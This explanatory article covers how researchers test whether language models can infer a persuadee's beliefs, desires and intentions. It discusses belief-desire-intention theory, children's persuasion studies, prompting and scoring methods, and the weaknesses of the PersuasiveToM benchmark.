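# Can language models infer a conversation partner's beliefs and desires during a persuasion dialogue, and how reliable are their predictions?

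## What it means to infer someone's beliefs and desires during persuasion

In a persuasion dialogue, one party (the persuader) tries to change what the other (the persuadee) believes, wants or plans to do. A good persuader keeps estimating the persuadee's state of mind and adjusts the argument to fit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now hold persuasive conversations with people, and researchers have begun to ask whether the models can make such estimates and how often those estimates are right. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from philosophy and child psychology.

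### Belief, desire and intention

Suppose Ines suggests to Daniel that they drive to the lake on Saturday. Daniel answers that it will rain and that he has set the day aside to do his taxes. Ines replies that the rain won't start until evening and that he can do his taxes on Sunday.

Daniel believes that rain will spoil Saturday. A belief is what a person takes to be true, so it can be mistaken, and Ines challenges this one with a fact about the timing. Daniel also wants the papers off his desk, and perhaps he wants to swim. These are desires, which events can satisfy or frustrate but cannot prove false. He intends to stay at home. Intentions are easy to confuse with desires because in most conversations people intend to do what they want. But Daniel could accept that the day will be dry, want very much to swim, and still stay at home because he has already decided to.

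This way of dividing up the mind is the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Bratman (1987). In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a 1992 essay that sums up the theory, Bratman argues that intending to do something in the future involves a commitment, which an older view leaves out. That view treats an intention as only a suitable belief and desire taken together: someone who raises an arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that the gesture will bring one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) puts it, "Intention is not merely predominant desire." A traveller who has committed to flying home on Sunday evening must work out how to get to the airport, and can't take an afternoon limousine because of a plan to meet an old friend. The traveller will also not normally reconsider whether to fly.

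Persuasion depends a good deal on how willing someone is to reopen a settled question. Bratman holds that it is often reasonable to carry out a plan one would have dropped on a second look, because reconsidering takes time and tends to upset other arrangements. Ines might therefore be right about Daniel's beliefs and desires and still be wrong about what he will do on Saturday.

Computer scientists later built software agents around the same three notions, and researchers who test language models now use them too, usually in a narrower sense. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about persuasive dialogues, treats belief as one party's view of the other's attitude to the proposal, and the persuadee's desire as how likely that person is to go along with it. Daniel's expectation of rain would not answer any of its belief questions, although it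 is probably what Ines most needs to know.

### Theory of mind, and why psychologists turned to persuasion

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what those others do. The usual test is a short story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. Bloom and German (2000) explain why the test uses a false belief. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could predict Sally's behaviour by thinking only about where the marble is. When her belief is false, the right answer suggests that the child is tracking it.

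Passing a false-belief test is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it looks. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that a child can pass by using the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them. They call this associative theory of mind, which maps cues to behaviour, and contrast it with understanding how beliefs cause actions. They also object that the child only watches the story's events rather than taking part in them.

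Persuasion seemed to avoid both objections. To change someone's mind on purpose, a persuader needs some idea of which belief is holding the other person back and what would happen if it changed. Karen Bartsch and Kamala London examined this in a 2000 study. According to *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (Barajas, Linero and Alarcón, 2022), children aged four to twelve had to pick the argument most likely to get a character's mother to buy a pet or a toy.

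The task is easiest to understand in a later version by Kołodziejczyk (2012), in *Korzystanie z informacji o przekonaniach w tworzeniu argumentu perswazyjnego* (roughly, "using information about beliefs in constructing a persuasive argument"). A girl called Basia wants a puppy. Her father thinks it may wreck the furniture while everyone is out, and her mother thinks it will make too much noise. The child being tested is asked what Basia should say to each parent. An answer earns a point only if it addresses the concern of the parent Basia is speaking to. Answering both times that the puppy is sweet earns no points, because it expresses what Basia or the child thinks and doesn't address either parent's concern.

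Kołodziejczyk gave six such stories to 165 children aged four to eight. When the children had to make up the argument themselves, four-year-olds answered the parent's doubt an average of 0.55 times out of four, and seven-year-olds 3.23 times. Understanding of false beliefs also rose with age, but not at the same pace. Among the six-year-olds, 76% succeeded on both basic false-belief stories, yet on average they answered the parent's doubt only 2.29 times out of four. With age held constant, basic false-belief scores still correlated modestly (0.32) with scores on the whole persuasion task.

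The evidence linking theory of mind to persuasion is mixed. Published accounts of a 2007 follow-up by Bartsch's group contradict each other. Barajas and colleagues write that it tied theory of mind to the choice of argument, while Kołodziejczyk reports that it found no such tie and that children who understood false beliefs often ignored the listener's stated doubt. In their own sample of 143 schoolchildren, Barajas and colleagues found that skill at attributing emotions, but not beliefs, predicted the quality of persuasion. Differences in tasks and ages may explain some of the mixed results.

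In Sato and Wakebe's stories, a mother objects to a pet bird because it would be noisy, and the good reply is to ask for a quiet one. Children of four and five found this harder when the mother held two beliefs, that a bird would be clean and that it would be noisy, because they first had to work out which belief was behind her refusal. Those who could not identify that belief could not answer the objection either. Knowing what someone believes is therefore of limited use to a persuader who cannot tell which belief matters. Older children may have a related difficulty. Samudra (2017), in *How Can I Persuade You?*, asked American third- and fifth-graders which reason a boy should give his parents for letting him play video games, that games are fun or that they teach skills. By third grade the children had a good intuitive sense of how to choose between such reasons, but they were much less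 able to explain that the choice depends on the listener. It was the ability to explain this that predicted how persuasive their own letters were.

A persuader can succeed without inferring what the other person believes or wants. A memorised argument, a rhetorical device or a fact the other person did not know can be enough, as Moore and colleagues stress in their criticism of open-ended persuasion studies. The child's task avoids some of this problem because the right argument depends on the parent. A free conversation between a language model and a stranger lacks this safeguard, so the stranger's change of mind is poor evidence of what the model inferred.

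### Recognition, forecasting and asking

Recognition is inferring a speaker's state of mind from something they have already said. When Daniel says that it is going to rain, any reader can very easily tell what he believes. Recognition can be quite hard if he says only "Saturday, in April?", because the reader has to infer that he means the weather. In both cases the evidence is in the text, and a model can do well by reading closely.

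Daniel has not yet spoken since Ines's reply, so judging whether he has been persuaded is forecasting, which means predicting a state of mind before the person says something that reveals it. The model has to estimate how much weight he gives the papers and whether he trusts her about the weather. The conversation so far may not contain the answer, and Daniel himself might not know yet, so a wrong forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread anything.

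Ines could also ask him what is really keeping him at home. To find out by asking, she has to notice that she is missing information, ask a question that will bring it out, and judge when the answers are good enough to act on. Moore and colleagues use a persuasion game, MindGames, to compare persuaders who see what the persuadee knows and values with persuaders who have to discover it in conversation. A test that gives the model a finished transcript cannot measure this skill, because the model has no chance to ask questions.

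All three are ways of estimating what the other person believes or wants. The case of the six-year-olds with the puppy suggests that using the estimate to choose a better argument is a separate ability. A high score on one ability is weak evidence for the others.

### Where the correct answer comes from

To mark a prediction right or wrong, a researcher needs to know the persuadee's state of mind, and the simplest way is to assign it. In their first experiment, Moore and colleagues used a computer program as the persuadee and gave it fixed values and limited knowledge about three policy proposals. The program answers truthfully when the persuader asks, never volunteers information, and changes its preference only when new information makes another proposal score higher on its values. Because the correct answer is known and rhetoric has no effect, a success is clear evidence that the persuader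 grasped the assigned state. It is much weaker evidence of how the persuader would do with Daniel, whose values are not written down and may shift as he talks. A human volunteer can play the assigned part, which makes the conversation more natural, but volunteers can be cooperative or swayed by rhetoric, and then the assignment no longer fully describes their state of mind.

Much of the benchmark literature instead relies on an onlooker, who reads the dialogue and labels what the persuadee seems to believe or want. For *PersuasiveToM*, graduate students labelled a small batch, and a language model prompted to follow their example labelled most of the rest. Such labels offer a useful and fairly easy way to test whether a model reads a conversation as other readers do, but they can't show that those readers are right. If Daniel's real objection is that he dislikes Ines's driving, and he is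 too polite to say so, the onlooker and the model will both wrongly name the tax papers as his reason. When a language model wrote the whole dialogue, as with the conversations that Yu and colleagues used, there is no real persuadee to ask, and an onlooker's reading is about the best standard available.

The remaining source is the persuadee's own report, usually survey answers from before and after the conversation. Moore and colleagues used it in their third experiment, where people acted on their own values and the researchers measured whether their beliefs had changed. Only this source can expose an error that every reader of the transcript shares, so it has the best claim to reflect what a person actually thinks. But Daniel may not want to admit the part about driving, or may never have put it into words. He may also say that he found Ines convincing just to be friendly. A survey at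 the end doesn't show which of her remarks moved him, and a survey after every remark might change the course of the conversation.

### Accuracy, consistency, agreement and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and it means little unless compared with the score from guessing. Random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of those with four options, so 60% is a weak result on a yes-or-no test but a respectable one with four choices. Guessing can score higher when one answer is more common than the others. If 70% of the persuadees in a collection refuse, a model that always answers "refuses" scores 70% without using any of the dialogue.

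A model can also answer most questions correctly and still make a mistake in nearly every conversation. Yu and colleagues measure whole-dialogue consistency by counting a dialogue as a success only if the model correctly answers every question of one kind in it, such as every question about what the persuadee wants as the conversation proceeds. If a dialogue has five such questions and a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right in only about 33% of dialogues (0.8 to the fifth power). In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult conversations, which would raise that figure somewhat.

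Where the correct answers come from onlookers, it matters how far the onlookers agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa measures how far annotators' agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If two annotators each mark 90 of the same 100 replies as refusals and 10 as acceptances, and they agree on 90 of the replies, their observed agreement is 0.90. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance (0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − 0.82 = 0.18), which gives about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *PersuasiveToM*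 uses Fleiss's kappa, which extends the comparison to more than two annotators. A high kappa shows that the labels are repeatable, but they can still be wrong if the annotators share a mistake.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. A model that states 90% confidence on a hundred predictions and gets seventy right is overconfident, and a persuader who trusted it would check its predictions too rarely. A well-calibrated model can still be of little use. If three in ten persuadees accept a proposal, a model that gives every one of them a 30% chance of accepting is perfectly calibrated, but a persuader can't use it to tell who is more likely to accept.

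## How a prediction is drawn out of a language model

A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. To get a prediction about a persuadee, a researcher has to write a text that the model will continue with a statement about that person's mind.

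Suppose Daniel now replies to Ines, "The lake would be lovely, I admit, but I'm not sure the taxes can wait until Sunday."

### Answering with a letter

The simplest method is a zero-shot prompt, which states the task without any worked examples:

> Ines is trying to persuade Daniel to spend Saturday at the lake. Their conversation so far: [conversation]. How likely is Daniel to go? A. Not likely. B. Neutral. C. Likely. Reply with one letter only.

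The model writes "B". Yu and colleagues use a similar prompt, with three options for the persuadee's desire and four for beliefs, which are attitudes such as "hesitant" or "curious". They shuffle the options so that a tendency to choose A doesn't raise a model's score.

That prompt tests recognition because it includes Daniel's reply. A researcher can turn it into a forecasting task by deleting the reply and asking the model about the one to come. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) does this with real debates from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. Its prompt states that the persuadee will speak again and lists four possible descriptions of the belief, emotion or intent that the next message will express. The model again answers with a single letter, which makes the two tasks look more similar than they are.

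To get a chain of thought, the researcher replaces the last line with an instruction to reason step by step and finish with "The answer is" and a letter. The model might write that Daniel likes the idea of the lake, that he still worries about his taxes, and that he has neither accepted nor refused, so the answer is B. Yu and colleagues end the prompt with the opening words of the reasoning, which the model continues. A program then searches the response for the letter. The reasoning can change the answer because it becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the letter. But a sensible account of Daniel's motives doesn't prove that the model chose B for those reasons.

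### What worked examples convey

A few-shot prompt puts solved cases before the one that matters:

> Priya suggests her gym to Tom. Tom isn't sure it would help him. Desire: A.
>
> Priya suggests the pool to Omar. Omar says it sounds fun but costs too much. Desire: B.
>
> Ines suggests the lake to Daniel. [conversation] Desire:

The model fills in "B". From the examples, it can learn that the answer is a single letter, what some of the labels are, and the rule that links them to what people say. That rule is slightly odd here, because Tom "isn't sure" but his label is A, for not likely.

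Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) used rules of this kind in *Think Thrice Before You Speak* to relabel 504 of the PersuasiveToM dialogues, scoring the persuadee's desire as −1, 0 or 1. At the first turn, a reply with only positive remarks about the proposal gets 1, one with only negative remarks gets −1, and a mixture gets 0. Expressions of uncertainty count as negative. Daniel's reply contains one remark of each kind, so its label would be 0. If he had said only that he wasn't sure the taxes could wait, the label would be −1, although most people would probably call him undecided.

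This affects how to interpret a model's mistakes. In one of the test dialogues, Mary urges John to study online privacy before a job interview, and John thanks her but isn't sure how relevant it is. The correct label is −1 ("Unwilling"), but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-8B all answered 0 ("Uncertain"). The prompt named these two options and "Willing", so a model that took John's words literally would choose "Uncertain". A single worked example in which "not sure" counts as unwilling might well correct the answer without improving the model's understanding of John. Ma and colleagues' system retrieves labelled examples that resemble the current dialogue, so some of its gains could come from showing the model how the labels are applied.

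The rule gets harder to guess as the conversation goes on. Under the written guidelines, an unanswered objection carries over to later turns. If Daniel's next remark were "We really should swim before the summer ends", the taxes would still count against the plan, and the label would be 0. But Ma and colleagues had a language model draft the desire labels, using a prompt that limits it to the current remark, which would give 1. People then checked and corrected the drafts, so someone choosing worked examples from such a collection may not know which rule a given label follows.

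Examples can also convey things their writers did not intend. Zamani and colleagues used a model to produce the correct answers for their test, and showed it a good and a bad description of the same persuadee. The pair was meant to teach the model to describe the state of mind without repeating the details of what the person wrote, but the emotion also changes, from frustrated and annoyed to resolute. Yu and colleagues' prompt for extracting a persuadee's intention includes three solved cases, and each answer repeats the opening clause of its sentence. One sentence begins "Mary wants excitement", which is also the answer. A model could follow this pattern by copying the clause, without inferring the intention.

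### Free text and fixed records

Ines can't work out what to say next from any of the letters alone. She needs to know the content of Daniel's belief, and the researcher can ask the model for it directly in one line of ordinary language. The model might answer, "Daniel thinks a day at the lake would be pleasant but doubts that he can leave his taxes until Sunday." A free-text answer can include an objection that nobody thought to list as an option. But free-text answers are awkward for a computer program to use, because the next one may be a whole paragraph or leave out half of what the program needs.

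A common compromise is a record in JSON, a text format that gives every piece of information a named field. Ma and colleagues used small JSON records for labelling, one with the desire and one with a list of beliefs. A fuller record for Daniel could look like this:

```json
{
  "beliefs": [
    {
      "words": "The lake would be lovely",
      "belief": "a day at the lake would be pleasant",
      "polarity": "positive"
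    },
    {
      "words": "I'm not sure the taxes can wait",
      "belief": "the taxes may not keep until Sunday",
      "polarity": "negative"
    }
  ],
  "desire": 0,
  "confidence": 0.8
}
```

There are two ways to get the answer in this form. The first is to ask for it in the prompt. Zamani and colleagues list the required fields there and forbid any text outside them. A program then tries to read the record and, if it fails, asks again, perhaps with the error message attached. Repeating an unchanged prompt helps only if the answer can change, which depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model would usually make the same mistake again. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.7, partly so that they could get a new answer whenever a model ignored the required format.

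The second way is constrained decoding, which prevents the mistake. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. After `"desire":` it allows only 0, 1 and the minus sign that begins −1. The record can then be invalid only if the model reaches its length limit before the closing bracket.

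The drawback is that the model has to answer in the terms provided. Suppose that, without this restriction, the probabilities for continuing the desire field would be 60% for "unclear", 20% for 0, 15% for the minus sign and 5% for 1. Blocking "unclear" raises the other three to 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The most likely entry is now 0, which a reader will take to mean that Daniel is hesitating, even though the model's most likely answer without the restriction was "unclear". A fourth permitted value for "cannot tell" would avoid this.

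The order of the fields matters because the model writes from left to right. If the desire comes first, the model has to produce a number before it has written down any of Daniel's words, and everything after that has to fit the number. After writing −1, it may well mention the taxes and leave out the lovely lake. The record above puts the quotation first, then the belief, then the desire, so the number can draw on both, just as an answer letter draws on a chain of thought. Putting a confidence before the answer would be even worse, because there would be no answer yet for it to refer to.

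Ma and colleagues also had to choose an order for their separate prompts. In the belief-desire-intention model, beliefs give rise to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to actions. A persuader sees only the last step, what the persuadee says, so their system works backwards. It first summarises the latest exchange to capture what the persuadee seems to intend, then estimates the desire, and finally infers the belief. The prompt for the belief includes the estimated desire, so an error about whether Daniel wants to go can lead to an error about why.

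A valid record can still be false. The program that reads it checks the brackets, field names and permitted values, none of which depend on what Daniel believes or wants. It can also check that the quoted words occur in the conversation, which catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may not support the belief beside it. If Daniel's main objection is that he dislikes Ines's driving, the record above passes these checks but is wrong about why he objects. The confidence of 0.8 is also generated text, and is informative only if the model is well calibrated.

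### Reading the probabilities

The model computes a probability for each of the letters before it writes "B" in reply to the first prompt. A researcher with access to these probabilities can use them in place of the letter. Suppose the probability of the first token is 0.27 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.09 for C, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, such as "The". Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.90 gives 0.30 for not likely, 0.60 for neutral and 0.10 for likely.

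The probabilities show differences that can't be seen from the letter alone. Another persuadee might get 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The answer would still be B, but this persuadee leans towards accepting, while Daniel leans towards refusing, which a persuader would like to know. Ma and colleagues read the desire from the first token's probabilities and combine them with the labels of similar past dialogues. They couldn't apply their method to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro because they had no access to those models' token probabilities.

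The numbers measure how likely the model is to write each letter, not how likely Daniel is to go. Only a comparison with many real outcomes can show whether the two agree. The method is also hard to combine with a chain of thought, because the first token is then the start of the reasoning, and by the time the model reaches the letter, the reasoning has often nearly determined it.

### Proposing and weighing several states of mind

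All the methods so far end with one account of Daniel. A cautious persuader would keep several in mind and see which one fits best as he goes on talking. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule:

P(state of mind | reply) ∝ P(reply | state of mind) × P(state of mind)

A state of mind is a more probable explanation for a reply if it was plausible beforehand and would have made that reply likely. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called thought tracing, which is built on this idea. A language model does all of the estimating. It first works out what the person did and perceived at each step. Working out what they perceived is easy in a two-person conversation, because Daniel presumably hears everything Ines says. The model then writes four hypotheses about the person's state of mind, which start with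 equal weight. At every later step, it rewrites each hypothesis to reflect what has happened since.

To weigh a hypothesis, the model judges how likely the person's latest words or actions would be if it were true, choosing from six phrases that run from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Kim and colleagues found that this worked better than reading the token probabilities. A program turns the phrases into numbers and scales them to add up to one. For Daniel's reply about the taxes, the result might be:

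| Hypothesis | Likelihood of his reply | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| He expects rain to spoil the day | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| He is worried about finishing his taxes | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| He doesn't want Ines to drive | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| He would rather spend Saturday alone | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Taxes are the most likely explanation, but the last two hypotheses remain possible, because people who don't want to give their real reason often give another one. Here the table is more useful to Ines than the JSON record, because it suggests that she should ask another question before she argues about Sunday.

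When nearly all of the weight falls on one hypothesis, tracking the others is wasted effort. The method measures this with the effective sample size, usually calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the weights in the table, it is about 3.0. If one hypothesis had a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, it would be about 1.4, below the threshold of 2 that Kim and colleagues set. The program would then draw four new hypotheses from the old ones in proportion to their weights, and most would be copies of the 0.85 hypothesis. If the wordings become too similar, the model paraphrases them. At the end, the model writes a weighted summary for each step, which a researcher can give to a model along with the original text when asking about the person.

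Thought tracing simplifies Bayes' rule. It weights each hypothesis by the latest words or actions alone, whereas a full calculation would multiply that weight by the one from the step before. Earlier steps still influence the result through the rewritten hypotheses and the copies that survive a redraw. Weighting cannot help, however, if the right hypothesis is missing from the list. Kim and colleagues examined stories in which someone searches a house and keeps coming across the same object without taking it. The models often proposed that the person wanted this object, although walking past it repeatedly suggests the opposite. Similarly, a model might suppose that Daniel cares about whatever Ines mentions most. Another system, *AutoToM* (2025), automatically builds an explicit model of the person and also estimates confidence.

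Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, judge a hypothesis by whether it predicts what the other party does next. Each hypothesis has a value V, which changes after every prediction:

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The system relies on a hypothesis once its V reaches 0.7. V starts at zero and rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 with successive correct predictions, so a hypothesis needs four in a row. One wrong prediction after that lowers V to about 0.23. Until some hypothesis reaches 0.7, the system acts on the newest one.

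Cross and colleagues built this method for computer games such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the other player makes many moves and a program can easily check whether a prediction came true. The persuasion dialogues in PersuasiveToM average only about five rounds, so a hypothesis formed after the persuadee's first reply could barely qualify before the conversation ended. What counts as a correct prediction is also less clear. If the model expects Daniel to bring up his taxes and he says that he has a lot on his plate, someone has to decide whether the prediction was correct.

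MetaMind divides the work among three copies of a language model with different instructions, called agents. The first proposes hypotheses about the person's state of mind. According to a review, *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), these cover beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and thoughts. The second revises the hypotheses in light of social norms, and the third writes a reply. In *MetaMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues choose between the revised hypotheses using a score that combines how plausible each one is in context with how much it depends on that context. Measuring this dependence is meant to penalise vague guesses such as "Daniel has some doubts", which would be plausible in almost any persuasion dialogue and would help Ines very little.

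The check against social norms makes sense for a system that has to reply tactfully, but it is a doubtful way to find out what someone thinks. The hypothesis that Daniel is making excuses to avoid Ines's driving is unflattering, but it may be true. MetaMind also needs changes to follow a whole conversation. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes a version that keeps and updates its picture of the user across turns. Ma and colleagues wrote new prompts to apply both MetaMind and Hypothetical Minds to persuasion.

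### Scoring the answers

A program can easily mark letters and desire values by comparing them with the correct label. But accuracy treats every error alike. If Daniel is willing, an answer of −1 counts as no worse than an answer of 0, although −1 might lead Ines to give up. When the size of an error matters, a researcher can report the average distance between the answer and the label.

Probabilities should be scored in a way that accounts for how sure the model was. The Brier score does this by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, counting the correct option as 1 and the others as 0. If Daniel's correct label is neutral, the prediction of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 scores 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.26. A perfect prediction scores 0, and complete certainty in a wrong option scores 2. The same method works for a confidence field.

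Researchers usually score the hypothesis methods indirectly. Kim and colleagues measured whether a model answered test questions better with the traced thoughts than without them, and Cross and colleagues measured how well their system played. Both are reasonable measures of usefulness, but a model's hypothesis can be poor even when its answer is right, and vice versa.

Free-text beliefs are the hardest to score, because two correct descriptions may share hardly any words. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each predicted belief with the correct one and give it 0, 0.5 or 1. According to the main text of their paper, a prediction scores 1 if it matches both the polarity of the belief and the reasons behind it, and 0.5 if it matches only the polarity. Suppose a model predicts that Daniel likes the lake but is worried about rain. The prediction scores 0.5 because it identifies one positive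 and one negative belief, but it misses the objection that Ines needs to answer. A model could therefore get many half points and still be little help in deciding what to say.

The judge's actual instructions, in the paper's appendix, differ in that even a perfect prediction earns only 0.5 when the correct belief is wholly positive or wholly negative. If 60 of the 100 turns in a test had such beliefs, a model that made no mistakes would earn 30 points on those turns and 40 on the rest, for a score of 70%. The instructions also don't specify a score for a prediction that gets one of two beliefs right and leaves out the other. A reader who doesn't know which version of the scoring rules produced a score can't tell how far it is from the maximum.

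A model judge may favour a familiar style or wording close to the reference. In this study, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, so some of the answers it marked were its own. Researchers can check a judge by having people mark a sample of the same answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and computing kappa between their marks and the judge's.

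## Tests on labelled persuasion dialogues

Researchers have mostly tested recognition with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. PersuasiveToM, by Yu and colleagues, is the benchmark built most directly for persuasion. It contains about 19,000 multiple-choice questions on 525 dialogues, fifteen from each of 35 domains such as education and technology. Each turn in these dialogues has one remark by the persuader and one by the persuadee.

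### What PersuasiveToM asks

In one of the dialogues, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but Alice had planned to go shopping. Six of the eight kinds of question cover the desire, belief and intention of each speaker. The other two require the model to predict which strategy Bob will use next and to judge whether the one he has chosen is effective.

The names of the belief questions are easy to misread. A "persuader belief" question is about what Bob thinks Alice's attitude to the tour is, so the persuader's column shows how well a model judges persuadees. A "persuadee belief" question is about what Alice thinks Bob's attitude is. Since Bob is trying to sell her the tour, the answer is often some form of keenness ("enthusiastic" at the first turn, "excited" at the second).

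The questions about the persuadee's intention come closest to what Ines needs to know about Daniel. The correct answers are short statements, such as that Alice wants to go shopping, and many aren't intentions in Bratman's sense. One worked example in the labelling prompt is that Oliver is concerned about failure, which is a worry. The answers also come from notes in which the persuader assesses the persuadee before choosing an argument, so a model that answers correctly has matched the persuader's assessment.

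The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and for people. The human answer was the majority vote of three computer science graduate students. Such a vote is usually more accurate than one person working alone.

| Question | Guessing | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Persuadee's attitude ("persuader belief") | 25.0 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
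| Persuader's intention | 16.7 | 78.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| Persuadee's desire | 33.3 | 84.6 | 50.1 | 68.7 |
| Persuader's attitude ("persuadee belief") | 25.0 | 87.9 | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Persuadee's intention | 25.0 | 94.5 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Persuader's next strategy | 25.0 | 86.8 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| Whether the strategy is effective | 50.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 95.9 |

The other seven models were GPT-4o-mini and six open models, five of which had between seven and nine billion parameters. All eight are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The reasons for them matter more because they affect how to interpret any later result on the same questions.

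Some questions are easier than they look. Bob wants Alice to come on the tour throughout the dialogue, so a model that always gave the same answer about his desire would probably score close to 100%. For the strategy question, the three wrong options are strategies from other turns of the same dialogue, so late in a conversation a model can rule out the ones Bob has already used and may have few left to choose from.

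### Attitude and desire

GPT-4o judged the persuadee's attitude correctly 89.5% of the time, about three points below the human score. It scored 50.1% on the persuadee's desire, the lowest of all eight models. InternLM-2.5-7B, a small open model, scored highest on desire at 71.5%, but did worse than GPT-4o on nearly everything else.

These results are strange because the two questions are about nearly the same thing. If Alice is hesitant about the tour, she is probably not very likely to go, and a model that correctly identifies her hesitancy nine times out of ten detects something about how she feels about the proposal. The difference more likely comes from the answer options. For the attitude question, Yu and colleagues drew one wrong option each from lists of positive, neutral and negative attitudes, and removed words too close in meaning to the right answer. Getting the general tone right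 therefore rules out two of the four options. When models got the persuadee's attitude wrong, they tended to choose a word with the right tone.

The three desire options form a scale from "not likely" to "likely", and the model has to guess where the labeller drew the lines. For example, at the second turn Alice finds the tour interesting but isn't sure it is worth giving up shopping for, and her label is "neutral". At the third she finds it intriguing but still wants to go shopping, and her label is "not likely". Both labels are defensible, but it would also be defensible to give the two replies the same label. GPT-4o may have understood Alice but drawn the lines elsewhere. Chain of thought raised its desire score by nearly 19 points and lowered its attitude score by six, which would be odd if both scores measured a single skill at reading the persuadee.

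Doubtful labels also complicate the question about the persuader's intention, in which the model picks one of six aims based on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as making something seem scarce or showing expertise. All eight models scored between 39% and 46%, with or without chain of thought. They too often chose the aim of making the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits. Yu and colleagues suspect that training that rewards safe and polite answers causes this. But in the example they print, Bob recommends Bali for its rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o answers that he is offering benefits, while the labelled answer is that he is presenting the trip as unique or scarce. Many people would agree with GPT-4o. A 2024 benchmark by Sakurai and Miyao had already tested intention detection in persuasive dialogues, but without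 PersuasiveToM's wider set of questions.

### Guessing from the turn number

Models made most of their mistakes about the persuadee's desire in the middle of the dialogue. Alice refuses at the start, wavers in the middle, and is inclined to agree near the end. Yu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble following a change of mind, and they may well be right. The models' mistakes about the persuader's desire came mostly at the start, before it was clear what the persuader wanted.

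A model that paid no attention to Alice could produce the same pattern. The dialogues come from DailyPersuasion, a synthetic collection, and they follow one plot. The persuadee starts out opposed and ends by agreeing to the proposal or at least considering it. So someone who had never read a word of the dialogue could answer "not likely" at the first turn, "likely" at the last and "neutral" in between. Suppose this rule were right for 90% of first and last turns and for half of the three turns between them. Over a five-turn dialogue it would score

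(2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 66%

The 90% and the half are made up, but the result is close to the real scores, since seven of the eight models scored between 61% and 71%. The paper's only baseline is random guessing, at 33%. A fairer baseline would use only the turn number, and it would be easy to compute. If it scored near 66%, the desire scores would be almost no evidence that the models had inferred the persuadee's desires from what was said.

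The attitude question has a milder version of the same weakness, because persuadees in these dialogues are more likely to be hesitant early and interested later. But a model still has to choose between particular words, and it probably couldn't reach 89.5% using turn numbers alone.

Real persuadees often stay opposed, change their minds twice or agree just to end the conversation. A model that had learned the usual course of a persuasion dialogue would do worst with these people. It would predict that Daniel was starting to agree by the fourth exchange, when he might be getting annoyed.

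### Who wrote the labels

Graduate students labelled the persuadee's desire and the persuader's intention in only 25 dialogues, about 5% of the total, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, did the rest. To check the result, Yu and colleagues sampled 100 dialogues and measured agreement between annotators. Kappa was 0.76 for the persuadee's desire and 0.78 for the persuader's intention. (The table that reports these values names the persuader's desire and the persuadee's intention instead. This looks like a slip, since the persuader's desire needed no annotators.)

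Those values are respectable, but the paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek-V3 counted as one of the annotators. If it didn't, the figures measure how well people agree with each other, not how well the model's labels match theirs.

The student panel matched the labels on 84.6% of the desire questions. Some of the disagreements must be careless answers, and others are probably bad or borderline labels. A model that gave the same answers as the panel would also score 84.6%, and a much higher score might only mean that the model had learned patterns specific to DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 16 points below the panel, and InternLM scored 13 points below it.

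Another problem is that some options marked wrong for the persuadee's intention may be reasonable answers. DeepSeek-V3 extracted the right options and wrote the wrong ones, using instructions that include some solved examples. In one example, the right answer is that James is more open to the idea, and a wrong one is that he is concerned about disruptions. But according to the persuader's note for that turn, the next argument should address any concerns about disruptions. If the test contains many items like this, a model could lose points for selecting a concern that the persuader had also identified.

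### Getting a whole dialogue right

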